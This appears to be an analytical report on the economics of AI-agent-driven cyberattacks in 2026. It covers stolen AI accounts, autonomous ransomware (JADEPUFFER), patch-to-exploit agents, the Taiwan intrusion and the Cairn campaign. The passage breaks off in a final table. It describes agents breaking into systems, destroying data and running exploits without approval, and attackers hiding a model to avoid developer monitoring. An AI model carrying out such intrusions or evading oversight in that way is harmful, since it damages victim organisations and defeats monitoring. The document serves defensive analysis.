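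Skill also affects how much an attacker earns from a breach. Let *q* be the chance of making money from a successful breach and *W* the average amount made when it pays off. The average profit from an attempt is then *pqW* − *c*, where *p* is still the chance of getting in and *c* the cost of the attempt. Suppose a beginner and an experienced criminal use the same agent and each get into one target in twenty. If the experienced criminal makes money from 30% of breaches and the beginner from 2%, the experienced one takes in fifteen times as much from the same number of attempts, even though the agent has made them equally good at breaking in.

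The gap may narrow, since agents already estimate what stolen data is worth and suggest ways to sell it. But a beginner still has to find a buyer who won't cheat him, or convince a victim that he will keep his word if paid, and then launder the proceeds. Unlike the attacker in Addis Ababa, who had only a document called "Goldmine", the Aurora operator could use a ransomware group's leak site and laundering channels.

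Experienced criminals use the same agents. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, collected prompt logs that attackers left behind when using Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Some used AI as a software engineer, in certain cases to write very sophisticated malicious code. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers in the study were of all skill levels and relied mostly on closed commercial models. So a paid service helps both people who can already hack and people who can't, and the experienced ones are better placed to catch its mistakes.

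Talos obtained its logs because attackers had exposed them by accident, and the same is true of the OALABS, Bissa, Aurora and retail cases. Careless attackers are probably more often beginners, so these cases don't show that most people who hack with AI are unskilled.

A broader count also suggests that people still do much of the work. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 attacks reported since 2023 in which the attackers used AI or credibly may have. In 197 of them the AI assisted a person, in 67 it worked semi-autonomously, and in 25 it ran on its own. AI carried out attack work semi-autonomously or alone in 13 of 80 attacks in 2025 and in 79 of 177 in 2026, up to 17 November, but in most of the 2026 attacks it still only assisted a person. The database counts published reports, so part of the rise may come from security companies looking harder for such cases.

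## Attacks that run on stolen AI accounts and cloud computing

The beginner in Addis Ababa probably paid little or nothing for his AI, because he had copied an agent from a server he broke into. Other criminals in 2026 looked for AI accounts and cloud computing to steal. Some used them to attack more organisations and others sold them. In both cases, the rightful owner got the bill.

Attackers can use several kinds of stolen credential. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use a model at the key owner's expense. A session token is issued by a service when a user logs in. Gizmodo's *There's a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins* explains that anyone who copies the token before it expires can use the account without the password or a second login check. Companies also have cloud accounts for renting computing from providers such as Google or Amazon,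 and a credential for one of these can let a thief rent machines and switch on AI services in the company's name.

### A mass credential theft in under six hours

In the second quarter of 2026, an attacker broke into one organisation's cloud and used it to steal credentials from many others. Google suspects the attacker was after money. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) made the case public in September. The attacker combined an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for several agents, and planned, built and ran the campaign in less than six hours.

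The instructions included playbooks, text files written in advance to guide the scanning and harvesting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). The agents managed the scans, fixed errors and switched between internet addresses without waiting for a person. They collected thousands of third parties' credentials, and even 2,000 in six hours would be more than five a minute.

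An ordinary scanning program can work that fast too. CyberInsider reports that Google saw no new hacking technique in the campaign and considered it important because of how quickly and independently the agents combined existing ones. The attacker saved money on building the scanner and keeping it running. At the $50 an hour used in earlier examples, six hours of a person's time costs $300, compared with $25,000 for the framework that took 500 hours to build. This comparison probably overstates the difference by leaving out the time the attacker spent preparing the playbooks.

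The scans looked legitimate because they came from the victim's own internet addresses. Defenders judge a connection partly by its source. A real company's address may have no history of attacks, and blocking it could also block that company's ordinary business. The victim's cloud therefore gave the attacker servers and legitimate-looking addresses, which other criminals have to pay for.

Reports differ on how autonomous Google thought attackers had become by September. SiliconANGLE reports that the company had not seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets. CyberInsider reports more narrowly that Google had not seen one that both discovered and exploited previously unknown flaws. The narrower claim fits the six-hour campaign better, because agents ran much of it but used known techniques. In November Google published a further report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: Agentic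 Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, which described attackers as increasingly using autonomous multi-agent frameworks.

Google found a platform called Recon on a different attacker's unsecured server. It sorted and tested more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for cloud and AI services. Each working cloud or AI credential could give the attacker more computing or model use for further thefts, at somebody else's expense.

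### The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing data on a large scale and threatening to publish it. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described several groups of hackers it suspected of being ShinyHunters affiliates. Each group used its own tools and methods, but they followed the same general plan, which usually began with stolen credentials.

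One French-speaking affiliate used ten rented cloud machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search their code for passwords and keys that programmers had left inside. These credentials, together with tokens stolen from GitHub, a site where programmers store code, gave the affiliate access in most of its confirmed breaches. The affiliate could collect credentials without choosing a victim, then see which organisations they gave access to.

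The affiliates also found AI keys during several intrusions. They used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. They broke into a French retail chain, probed an online identity company and continued an attack on a non-profit they had already breached. The French-speaking affiliate also used the key to work on a website for selling stolen payment cards. Anthropic says the thieves took the keys from its customers and did not break into Anthropic's systems.

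The developer can still see requests made with a stolen key, even though the key disguises who is making them. This is presumably how Anthropic could list what the affiliates did with it. A suspected Chinese espionage group avoided such monitoring by hiding an open-weight model in a victim's cloud, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026).

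Another affiliate specialised in reaching many organisations through one supplier. It broke into a company that provides software over the internet and took data belonging to about 200 of that company's customers. It then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for corporate Microsoft accounts from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work, but Anthropic does not say that they ran on a stolen key.

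The affiliate collected about one set of tokens a minute, and a single successful intrusion gave access to all 2,100 because they came from a store of login sessions. The cost per victim therefore depends heavily on the choice of target. If a breach costs $400, as in the earlier example of an agent that succeeds one time in twenty, and yields data on 200 organisations, the cost is $2 per organisation. Criminals attacked suppliers for this reason before they had agents. Agents help with the work after the break-in, including learning how an unfamiliar system stores its data and writing programs to copy it out. Anthropic found that another breach, of a business software company, took only hours from first access to bulk theft.

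### The trade in stolen AI access

Researchers first documented the theft of model access through cloud credentials in mid-2024, according to the security company Sysdig. They called it LLMjacking, after cryptojacking, in which criminals use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. By 2026, some groups specialised in breaking in and others in selling the stolen access, according to *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026). The sellers run gateways that pool many stolen keys, so a customer can send requests to one place without needing to know whose account is billed.

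Victims' losses can grow quickly. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with Mandiant, draws on break-ins at finance, retail, technology and transport companies. Some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a day. Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026) reports that in one case the thieves made more than 500,000 requests to models in under eight hours, or about 17 a second. Several victims had never switched on the AI services the thieves used.

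One gateway sold unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and left a single company with almost $1 million in model costs. The seller had to put effort into stealing the access but paid nothing for the tokens, so its price had little to do with the developer's price.

Some cheap access comes from promotional credit. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes a service called Poison Claude that charges 5% to 15% of the official price per token. The service says it buys accounts that come with bonus credit and spreads customers' requests among them. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* reports that such sellers also exploit free sign-up offers and credits meant for start-ups. The AI developer, or the cloud company that gave the credit, bears much of the cost.

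Buyers can be cheated as well. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold discounted access to Claude but secretly passed the requests to another model. The group's software also stole customers' own Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers. A weaker model may be a poor bargain for a hacker, even at a low price. If it halves the chance of success while spending per attempt stays the same, each successful breach costs twice as much.

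### Why the price has risen

Google found that the average price of stolen AI accounts on criminal marketplaces more than doubled during 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*). These included accounts for Gemini, Claude and coding tools such as Cursor.

Kasada, a company that sells protection against automated attacks, reported that sales of paid AI accounts on the criminal markets it monitors rose from an average of six a day to 3,845 in the first quarter of 2026, while supply stayed about the same. The rise in both sales and prices suggests growing demand, since a shortage alone would normally raise prices but reduce sales. However, the figures cover only those markets, and sales started so low that the 640-fold increase is a poor guide to the size of the whole trade.

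Hackers are only part of that demand. American developers do not officially offer their main models in mainland China. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes middlemen who sell Claude tokens there for as little as 10% of the usual price. Many of these customers are programmers who want a good model. A doubled price for stolen accounts is therefore weak evidence about how many people are using AI to break into organisations.

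Morris, in *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, attributes the thefts to the high price of legitimate access. Developers' restrictions are another reason, because someone who has been banned, or refused service because of where they live, may want a stolen account even if it costs as much as a legitimate one. Bans can also increase demand for stolen accounts, because a buyer who loses one needs another.

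Stolen access to AI models sells far below the official price. Google's researchers found discounts of up to 97%, according to *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*, a Chinese article by 龙玥 about a *Financial Times* interview with Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist. If developers' restrictions made ordinary frontier models scarce for criminals, buyers would probably pay more than the official price. The discount partly reflects the risk that the account will stop working, but some sellers promise a free replacement if that happens. The restrictions therefore appear to have made access less convenient without making it expensive.

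The most closely guarded models are harder to buy or steal. Anthropic tracked a Russian-speaking criminal who tricked an AI company's testing system into revealing its keys, used them for further attacks, and then targeted about thirty AI companies in four days. The criminal wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and tried more than a dozen ways to get it without success.

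### What the attacker pays

How much a buyer saves with a stolen account depends on the account's price and how many tokens the buyer uses before losing access. Someone who pays $60 and uses tokens officially priced at $600 pays 10% of the official price. If the account's price doubles to $120 and it lasts half as long, the buyer gets $300 worth of tokens and pays 40%. Faster detection can therefore raise an attacker's costs even when the attacker always finds another account.

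Official prices greatly overstate what many of these attackers spend. Suppose the $20 per attempt in the earlier example all goes on model use. A 97% discount reduces it to 60 cents, and if one attempt in twenty succeeds, the cost per successful breach falls from $400 to $12. But if the operator also spends two minutes on each attempt, at $50 an hour, labour adds $1.67 per attempt. Each breach then costs about $45, nearly three-quarters of it labour, so further discounts on tokens would save the attacker very little.

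An attacker who steals AI access directly may pay nothing for tokens. Anthropic describes a politically motivated hacker who spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a ten-day campaign for which the victims paid most of the bill.

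Agents tend to get further when they can use more tokens, so an attacker who gets free tokens through a stolen key has little reason to stop one early. But even at 60 cents a target, an agent would have cost more than $1,200 per breach in the Bissa campaign, far more than a simple scanner.

Stealing access takes work too, and the thief can lose it without warning. The owner may notice the bill, or a spending limit may cut the thief off within hours. Hultquist warned that theft is easiest to miss just after a company has installed new AI systems, because the company expects its computing use to jump. He also pointed out that attackers get their computing at a large discount while defenders pay the full price.

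If a developer detects the attacks and bans the stolen account, the victim may lose a service that its staff depend on. A thief who has other stolen keys can switch to one of those.

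## Attacks reported to have had no human in the loop

An attacker with cheap stolen access to a model spends mostly on the operator's time. In the earlier example, an attack that needed no operator would cut the cost per breach from about $45 to $12. An attacker who pays the official price for tokens would save the same $33, but from a total of $433.

In the second half of 2026, researchers announced three attacks in which agents supposedly needed no human attention, and each was reported as a first. In July Sysdig reported the first ransomware operation that a language model had run from start to finish. Experts believe an attack on Taiwan, made public in August, was the first fully autonomous one against government agencies, according to Egypt Independent's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026). In November Google announced that attackers had automated both finding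 and exploiting flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time" (quoted in Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*).

These claims can all be true, because one is about extortion, one about government targets and one about finding and exploiting flaws. But researchers don't agree on what counts as a fully autonomous attack. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* reports that Google said in September it had seen no attack that was fully autonomous from end to end. The first two announcements had already come out by then. Anthropic's September report also described an unsupervised pipeline similar to what Google called new in November.

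### JADEPUFFER

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an extortion attempt by an unidentified operator whom Sysdig named JADEPUFFER. The operator's AI agent got in through a known flaw in Langflow, free software for building AI applications, on a server open to the internet. It searched the machine for AI keys, cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and database passwords. Then it scanned the internal network, took more credentials from a file store that still had its default password, and set up a program that contacted the attacker every half hour.

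The real target was a separate server that held a company's databases and a service storing the settings for its other programs. The agent logged in to the database with full administrative rights, though Sysdig did not see where it got the password. The agent then took over the settings service, spent about eight minutes checking whether it could break out of the database into the machine running it, and moved on to extortion.

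The agent encrypted all 1,342 stored settings, deleted the originals and left a ransom note with a Bitcoin address and an email address. It then deleted whole databases, choosing those it had labelled most valuable. According to a comment in its code, it had already copied the data to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy.

Paying the ransom would not have restored the settings, because the agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once, and neither saved it nor sent it to anyone. WatchGuard's *Ransomware* therefore describes the attack as effectively a wiper, a program that destroys data, rather than true ransomware.

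The best evidence that no person was typing is how the agent recovered from failures. It created an administrator account on the settings service but could not log in. Twelve seconds after the failed login it was testing two possible explanations at once, and 19 seconds later it deleted the account and recreated it by a different method. The login then worked. A person could hardly have found the cause and written the 15-line correction in 31 seconds. A prepared script could have acted as fast, but its author would have had to foresee that particular failure, and the agent also made several other repairs that were specific to the problem it had met.

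Clark's other evidence is weaker. The commands were full of comments explaining each step and ranking the victim's databases. People rarely annotate commands they will use once, whereas language models routinely do. The comments show that a model wrote the commands, but a person asking a chatbot for them would have received similar comments. The agent also acted on plain-language text that somebody had planted on the target, which a scanner could not have understood. The planted text, and a reference to a "jail", suggest that the Langflow server was a decoy for studying attackers. The agent responded to such text in sessions weeks apart, so a person, or a schedule set by a person, probably started it more than once.

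The Bitcoin address appears as a standard example in Bitcoin's documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. In that case, any ransom would have gone to a stranger. But the address also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, and Sysdig could not rule out that the operator controls it.

Aaron Walton of the security company Expel thinks a person was still directing the model. He thinks that person was unskilled, since nobody had kept the decryption key (Scholes, 2026, *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*). His view is compatible with Sysdig's if the person gave directions only before the attack began. Somebody must have obtained a model, connected it to tools and servers, and given it the aim of extortion. That person may also have supplied the database password. According to Callahan (2026, *The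 Ransomware That Runs Itself*), the same attacker had used a second tool, ENCFORGE, against the same environment by the end of July.

Clark concludes that the skill needed to run ransomware has dropped to "whatever it costs to run an agent", which is close to nothing on a stolen AI account. That covers the cost of an attempt, but profit also depends on *q*, the chance of making money from a successful breach. A victim might pay before learning that the key is gone, but if the payment address belongs to a stranger, *q* is zero and the attacker earns nothing even if attempts are free. Ten minutes of checking by a competent person, about $8 at $50 an hour, could have saved the key and confirmed the address, so cutting that labour is not worth the money saved.

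### exploit_agent

When a software company publishes a fix, an attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not installed the fix. Skilled people did this by hand long before language models. Google found a system that automates this, which it calls exploit_agent, on a server the attackers had left exposed.

*Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes a system that continuously compares the code of popular web applications before and after each announced fix. When it identifies a likely flaw, it drafts an exploit and runs it without waiting for approval. It uses several frontier models, as well as models running on hardware the attackers choose.

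The server also held data from victims, which suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. It contained scripts for guessing passwords, exploring networks and installing webshells, small programs that let an attacker control a web server remotely. One script removed webshells left by rival attackers, so the operator evidently expected that others had already broken into some of the same sites. This suggests that many of the sites were poorly defended.

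Google named no group or state, but described the attackers as Russian-speaking because of comments in the code. One comment is an instruction to the user to enter the AI keys "right here, not in the chat", which means a person had to supply them. The wording also sounds like advice from an AI coding assistant, so a model may have written part of the system.

Otto says AI ran every stage of the intrusion, but the sentence he quotes from Google covers only finding and exploiting flaws. The stolen data is good evidence that the attackers broke into real websites, but some of it could have come from the password-guessing scripts rather than the agents. Neither Otto nor Riley reports how many websites the agents entered, how often they failed or what they cost to run, so nobody can calculate a cost per successful breach from their accounts.

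### From fix to attack

Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to aim language models at flaws with a published fix than at unknown ones, because the material to study is limited. Somebody studying a fix already knows that there is a flaw and roughly where it is, while a search for an unknown flaw may cover a whole program and find nothing.

A known flaw becomes less useful to attackers as website owners install the fix. Suppose 10,000 websites have the flaw, and each week half of those still vulnerable install the fix. An attacker who needs two weeks to build an exploit can use it against 2,500 sites, while one who needs a day can use it against about 9,000. The faster attacker has more than three times as many targets, so developing the exploit costs less per target.

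Attackers have recently exploited some flaws within days of disclosure. In late August 2026, they exploited two flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers, before a fix was available. Once the flaws were public, security researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day. Riley reports that four days after disclosure, the security company GreyNoise was tracking a campaign that went on to hit hundreds of organisations, probably using AI-built exploits. In February, one group had exploited a newly disclosed flaw in BeyondTrust's software within four days, and five more groups had within a week, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*, an article for The Record. An AI research agent had found that flaw, but this doesn't show that the attackers used AI to exploit it.

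Exploits that appear quickly do not always work. After the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used for websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. A system that automatically runs the exploits it drafts would waste many attempts on code like this, although each failure may use only a few tokens.

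According to Google figures reported by Greig, attackers exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose from about 11 to about 18. Google attributed the rise mainly to the rapid use of disclosed flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days", which are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about them. Its researchers said only that it was "possible" that attackers found AI more useful for exploiting disclosed flaws than for zero-days.

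Exploited zero-days also increased. According to Otto, Google counted 22 in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. If Google used the same definitions throughout, exploited zero-days rose from eight per month in 2025 to about 12 in the first eight months of 2026, while other exploited flaws rose from fewer than three to about five. In that case, the rapid exploitation of disclosed flaws grew by a larger percentage, but zero-days accounted for more of the total increase.

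None of these counts shows that AI caused the rise, because they don't include how each flaw was exploited. August was also only one month, and the two PaperCut flaws may account for two of its 22 zero-days. Total disclosures more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, so people were finding many more flaws of every kind, and investigators might previously have missed some of the extra zero-days. exploit_agent doesn't explain the zero-day count, because it attacks flaws that already have a fix.

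### The campaign against Taiwan

The July 2026 attack on Taiwan was probably espionage. Dream, an Israeli company that sells AI and cyberdefence, discovered it after finding an archive of about 1,400 of the attackers' files. The operator had combined two free agents, Hermes and OpenClaw, into a framework that ran up to eight agents at a time. Over four days the agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into 85 accounts and copied 2,500 personnel records, Egypt Independent reports, and the attack extended to the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. According to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, Dream considered some of the decisions fully autonomous, including one to follow a link to documentation for the government's login system. Taiwan's digital ministry instead described a "hybrid approach" of conventional hacking and agents, and said the affected bodies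 had successfully "handled" the incident (AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*, 2026). Neither Dream nor the ministry confirmed who was responsible, although the attackers' notes were in the simplified Chinese characters used in mainland China.

Collin Hogue-Spears of Black Duck, a software security company, accepts that agents ran the whole intrusion but says in TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* that they "invented nothing new to run it with". Every confirmed way in, he says, used a familiar weakness, such as an exposed development system or a password based on an employee number. The framework also looked for unknown flaws, but none of its findings led to a confirmed exploit on the live systems. Dream concluded that the cost of a competent attack "has collapsed", but the campaign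 supports this only for targets with such weaknesses, not for well-defended ones.

### Speed and noise

Google found that agents running without restrictions leave a noisy trail, which for now makes them easier to detect. Otto describes this as trading stealth for speed. If each action has a chance *d* of raising an alarm, the chance that *k* actions raise at least one is

1 − (1 − *d*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

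JADEPUFFER's agent sent more than 600 commands. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of raising an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm would be about 45%, compared with about 6% for a careful person who needed only 60 commands.

In the PaperCut campaign, one intruder went from a first foothold to control of the victim's whole Windows network within minutes. A defender who read the alerts the next morning would have been too late, however many the attack had set off. Speed therefore partly makes up for being easy to detect when the attacker wants to steal data and leave, though it is less useful to a spy who hopes to stay for months.

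A noisy attack can also be hard to recognise. Hogue-Spears thinks the Taiwan intrusion would have looked in ordinary logs like a security scan, which websites receive all the time. The order of events across several systems revealed the attack. For example, an account logged in and then opened pages it had never used. Defenders who look at each system separately would miss this. But if they can capture an agent's commands, they may learn more than they would from a human intruder, because, as Clark points out, the comments explain what the agent is trying to do.

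### What people still did

The three cases differ in how much human work investigators could see or infer.

| | JADEPUFFER | exploit_agent | Taiwan campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of targets | Unknown. The operator may have supplied the main target and its password | New fixes determined which flaws to use. The French focus suggests that a person chose the victims | The operator presumably chose the government. Agents found the connected systems |
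| Building the system | An unidentified operator | Russian-speaking attackers, perhaps with AI help | An operator using two free agents |
| Intervention during the attack | Sysdig saw none | Google reported none in finding and exploiting flaws | Dream reported none. The ministry described a mixture of human and agent work |
| Proceeds | No known payment, and perhaps no way to receive one | Stolen data, with no known sale | Personnel records, probably for intelligence |

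People built or assembled the systems used in these attacks and gave them a purpose, unlike in the summer incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. None of this evidence suggests that an agent decided by itself to commit crimes. "No human in the loop" refers only to the period between the launch of an attack and the use of what the agents took.

Even in these cases, the evidence has gaps. Sysdig saw the commands reach the victim but could not see the operator's side. Google and Dream had the attackers' own files, which are better evidence of how a system works, but a system that can run without approval may still have had a person watching and intervening. CyberScoop's headline, *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, uses the more cautious term "near-autonomous" for this or a similar reason.

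The Taiwan attack came in 12 waves. If a person started each wave, the attack took at least 12 human decisions in four days, compared with four to six in each GTG-1002 attack. The Taiwan agents would still have needed less attention per system, since they mapped 21 systems. The number of decisions per target is therefore a better guide to the labour saved than whether an attack was autonomous.

By that measure, exploit_agent could save the most, because one person can set it up and leave it to attack a new group of websites after every fix. The operator would still have to replace AI keys that stop working, repair the system and find buyers for the data. If this took five hours a week at $50 an hour, labour would cost $250 a week regardless of how many websites the agents broke into. That would be $250 per breach if they broke into one website, or $2.50 if they broke into a hundred.

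## More than 100 companies breached for about $5,000

In a campaign that came to light in October 2026, a Chinese-speaking criminal sent agents against more than 1,200 websites, mostly online shops, and they got into sites belonging to more than 100 companies. The model use cost an estimated $5,000, which is the source of the well-known figure of $50 per breach. Investigators have estimated both the failures and the running costs of this campaign, but neither is public for exploit_agent, so nobody can work out its cost per breach.

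### Cairn and its author

The operator ran the agents with Cairn, the free framework in which agents post their discoveries to a shared board. SourcePulse's *Cairn by oritera*, an entry in a directory of open-source software, describes it as a general-purpose engine for problems with a known start, a known goal and an unknown route, and suggests uses including mathematical proofs and hacking competitions. About a month after its creation, Cairn had 1,212 stars on GitHub, where programmers use stars to bookmark projects.

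Cairn's author, who uses the name le1xia0, wrote on X that the platform "was not designed for hacking attacks" and that any harmful use was unintended. The author acknowledged a message from Reuters but did not immediately answer its questions, according to the Reuters story in Claims Journal.

Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge partly supports the author's account. He considers it inaccurate to call Cairn a penetration testing engine, because it can work towards any goal a user defines. But the SourcePulse entry also describes autonomous penetration testing as the software's first trial, so breaking into systems was a known use from the start. The author may have had only authorised tests in mind. Nothing in the published descriptions suggests that Cairn checks whether its user has permission.

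### Unlocked control panels

Fagerland started looking for Cairn after Gambit Security named it in September as one of the payment card thief's tools. Frameworks like Cairn often have a control panel that opens in a web browser. Most of the panels he found required a login, but many Cairn users had left theirs open. He found a handful at first, and more came online within days. From about 2 October he could read the tasks that criminals set and follow the agents' progress.

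The targets, language and instructions showed that the same people ran many of the panels. *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) reports at least three separate attackers. One stole a large collection of payment card data, and another tried to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. The people behind the malicious panels all appeared to want money, though at least one espionage campaign has also used Cairn.

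The Chinese-speaking operator was by far the most active. Fagerland linked 14 panels and more than 1,100 tasks to this operator, whom he tracks as AIA0001. He sometimes wrote of a "group", while Reuters described a single hacker, so the number of people involved is uncertain.

The panels also exposed the criminals' own secrets. One task contained a login that gave full control of the server where an attacker stored stolen data. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) reports that NorForge found hundreds of passwords and keys across the panels, and that an automated check classified 11% of them as valid. Another criminal who found an open panel could have used those credentials without paying for any hacking attempts.

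### Three weeks of attacks

The campaign began on 25 September. A typical task described its targets as working shops in the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia, with traffic between 200,000 and 1.5 million. A browser program had already confirmed that each site accepted orders. Fagerland thinks the operator had automated much of the work of preparing tasks and feeding them to the agents.

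The operator's instructions briefly described some preferred ways of breaking in, using fewer than 100 Chinese characters, or perhaps 60 English words. By contrast, the card thief in Gambit's investigation typed 1,951 instructions into one framework. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) concludes that the Chinese-speaking hacker "did almost none of the work". That fairly describes the break-ins, but somebody had to build the list of shops and the system that turned it into tasks.

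By mid-October the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites, an average of nearly 60 a day. Successful intrusions took about 23 hours. If the failures lasted as long, roughly 55 attempts were running at any moment, and the whole campaign used about 27,600 hours of agent time. A person working 40 hours a week would need 13 years to work that many hours, although an agent may not get the same amount done in an hour as a person.

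The agents appear to have used Anthropic's Claude Code and models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Some of their work impressed Fagerland, who has nearly thirty years' experience in security. At one large company, they found no weakness in the main public application, so they searched for related systems and found an exposed control panel. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they could run commands on its server. Fagerland said this was "not script kiddie stuff", meaning it was beyond a beginner who runs other people's tools.

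He sees the campaign as evidence that agents anyone can buy can carry out complex intrusions from start to finish without human help. The example supports his claim about complexity, since a scanner with a fixed list of flaws would have stopped at the first application. But it is one of more than 100 breaches, and he may have picked it because it was unusual, so it doesn't show how many of the other sites had simple weaknesses.

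### What the victims confirmed

Fagerland did not name the victims. Reuters identified them by independently examining the operator's Cairn activity, then asked them what had happened. The three best-known were farm equipment maker Deere, home appliance maker SharkNinja and engine maker Cummins.

Deere said it had taken "necessary remediation actions" and had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. SharkNinja said it had contained the threat, and that the intruder had reached a standalone site that held only product support information. Cummins was investigating a report of a possible attack on a website run by a supplier. Claims Journal reports that two smaller businesses also acknowledged a breach and that the other victims did not reply.

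Four companies acknowledged an incident, and a fifth was looking into one. NorForge also made some checks itself. *駭客用AI代理入侵網站，Cairn逾20個控制台曝露紀錄* (林, 2026) describes one at a large supplier of hardware parts, where the researchers opened the address given in a completed task and found the attacker's backdoor still working. These confirmations make it very unlikely that the agents invented the whole campaign, but they are too few to show how many of the 100 or more claimed breaches were real.

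The replies also show that "100 companies" can mislead, because the agents broke into websites, and a company's support site may not be connected to its payroll, designs or customer records. A site like SharkNinja's is little use to a card thief if it takes no payments. Either the operator failed to screen out some unsuitable sites or had other plans for them.

### The price of a breach

With *c* as the cost of an attempt and *p* as its chance of success, the figures reported by Reuters give

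*c* = $5,000 / 1,200 ≈ $4.17

*p* = 100 / 1,200 ≈ 8.3%, or one in twelve

*c*/*p* ≈ $50.

An operator who paid only for tokens would therefore break even if each breach earned $50. The figure was $400 in the invented example at the start, because that agent's attempts cost more and succeeded less often.

The card thief in Gambit's investigation spent more on each target and succeeded more often, at a model cost of about $99 per breach. The Cairn operator's agents failed eleven times out of twelve, but each attempt cost so little that a successful breach cost about half as much as the card thief's. A criminal who doesn't care which shops they breach can tolerate a high failure rate.

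But Gambit's figure is firmer because it comes from the operator's own accounts. NorForge could not see how many tokens the Cairn agents used, and acknowledged considerable uncertainty. Radar Digital reports that NorForge estimated each task cost about $5, including interrupted and failed ones, and that about 10% succeeded. At those rates, 1,100 tasks would cost $5,500 and produce 110 breaches, or $50 per breach again. The two calculations agree because they rest on the same estimate, so neither confirms the other.

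The card thief's records suggest that $5 may be too low. If the 101 scans with a recorded price took up all 633 hours of that operator's scanning, they cost about $4 an hour. At that rate, a 23-hour attack would use more than $90 of tokens. If the eleven failed attacks for each successful one lasted as long, a breach would cost about $1,100. The comparison is rough, because the two operators used different software and Cairn's agents may have spent much of the 23 hours waiting for websites to respond. Even so, the true cost of a breach could be many times $50.

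The cost of a breach also depends on the mix of models used. Open models can be less expensive than closed ones of similar ability, though possibly harder to set up, according to Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who spoke to Forlini (2026) for *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*. Suppose an attempt costs $2 with the cheaper model and $20 with the more expensive one. At the same success rate, a breach costs about $46 if one attempt in ten uses the more expensive model, and $132 if half of them do. An operator with stolen accounts might have paid much less than the official price, though.

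The success rate is also uncertain, because groups counted a task as complete at different points. 林 notes that some tasks ended once the agents had confirmed a weakness, while others aimed for lasting access. If only half of the counted successes gave the operator a usable way back in, the cost per usable success doubles to $100.

None of these corrections brings the cost close to that of human labour. The skilled attacker in the invented example needed $10,000 per breach, nine times the $1,100 figure based on the card thief's hourly rate. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineering professor at the University of Illinois, told Forlini that agents work at a "fraction of the cost of human attackers". The evidence supports his claim for break-ins, but not necessarily for a whole criminal business.

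### Costs beyond the tokens

Servers probably add little to the $50 per breach. If each of the 14 panels ran on a machine costing $50 a month, the total would be $700, or $7 for each of 100 breaches. Forty hours spent preparing the list of shops and the task system, at the $50 an hour used in earlier examples, would add $20 per breach.

Turning access into money may cost much more, because the operator has to repeat at least some of the work for every victim. Fagerland thinks AIA0001 wanted lasting access to shops and payment systems so it could make money from them later. Cross (2026) says in *AI Agents Breach 100+ Firms for $50 Each, NorForge Reports* that the agents planted tools that would let the operator return and steal customers' card details as they paid. The operator would then have to add code to each shop's payment page, collect the cards, sell them and launder the proceeds. Ten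 hours of this work per shop would cost $500.

The risk of arrest could add a similar amount. If an arrest would cost the operator $500,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of happening, the expected loss is $50,000, or $500 per breach across 100 breaches. The risk would add $5,000 per breach only if the arrest were certain.

If *m* stands for all these other costs per breach, the attack pays when

*V* > *c*/*p* + *m*.

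The table applies this to the Cairn operator and to the skilled person in the earlier example.

| Other costs per breach | Break-even value with agents | Break-even value for a skilled person | How many times cheaper agents are |
|---|---|---|---|
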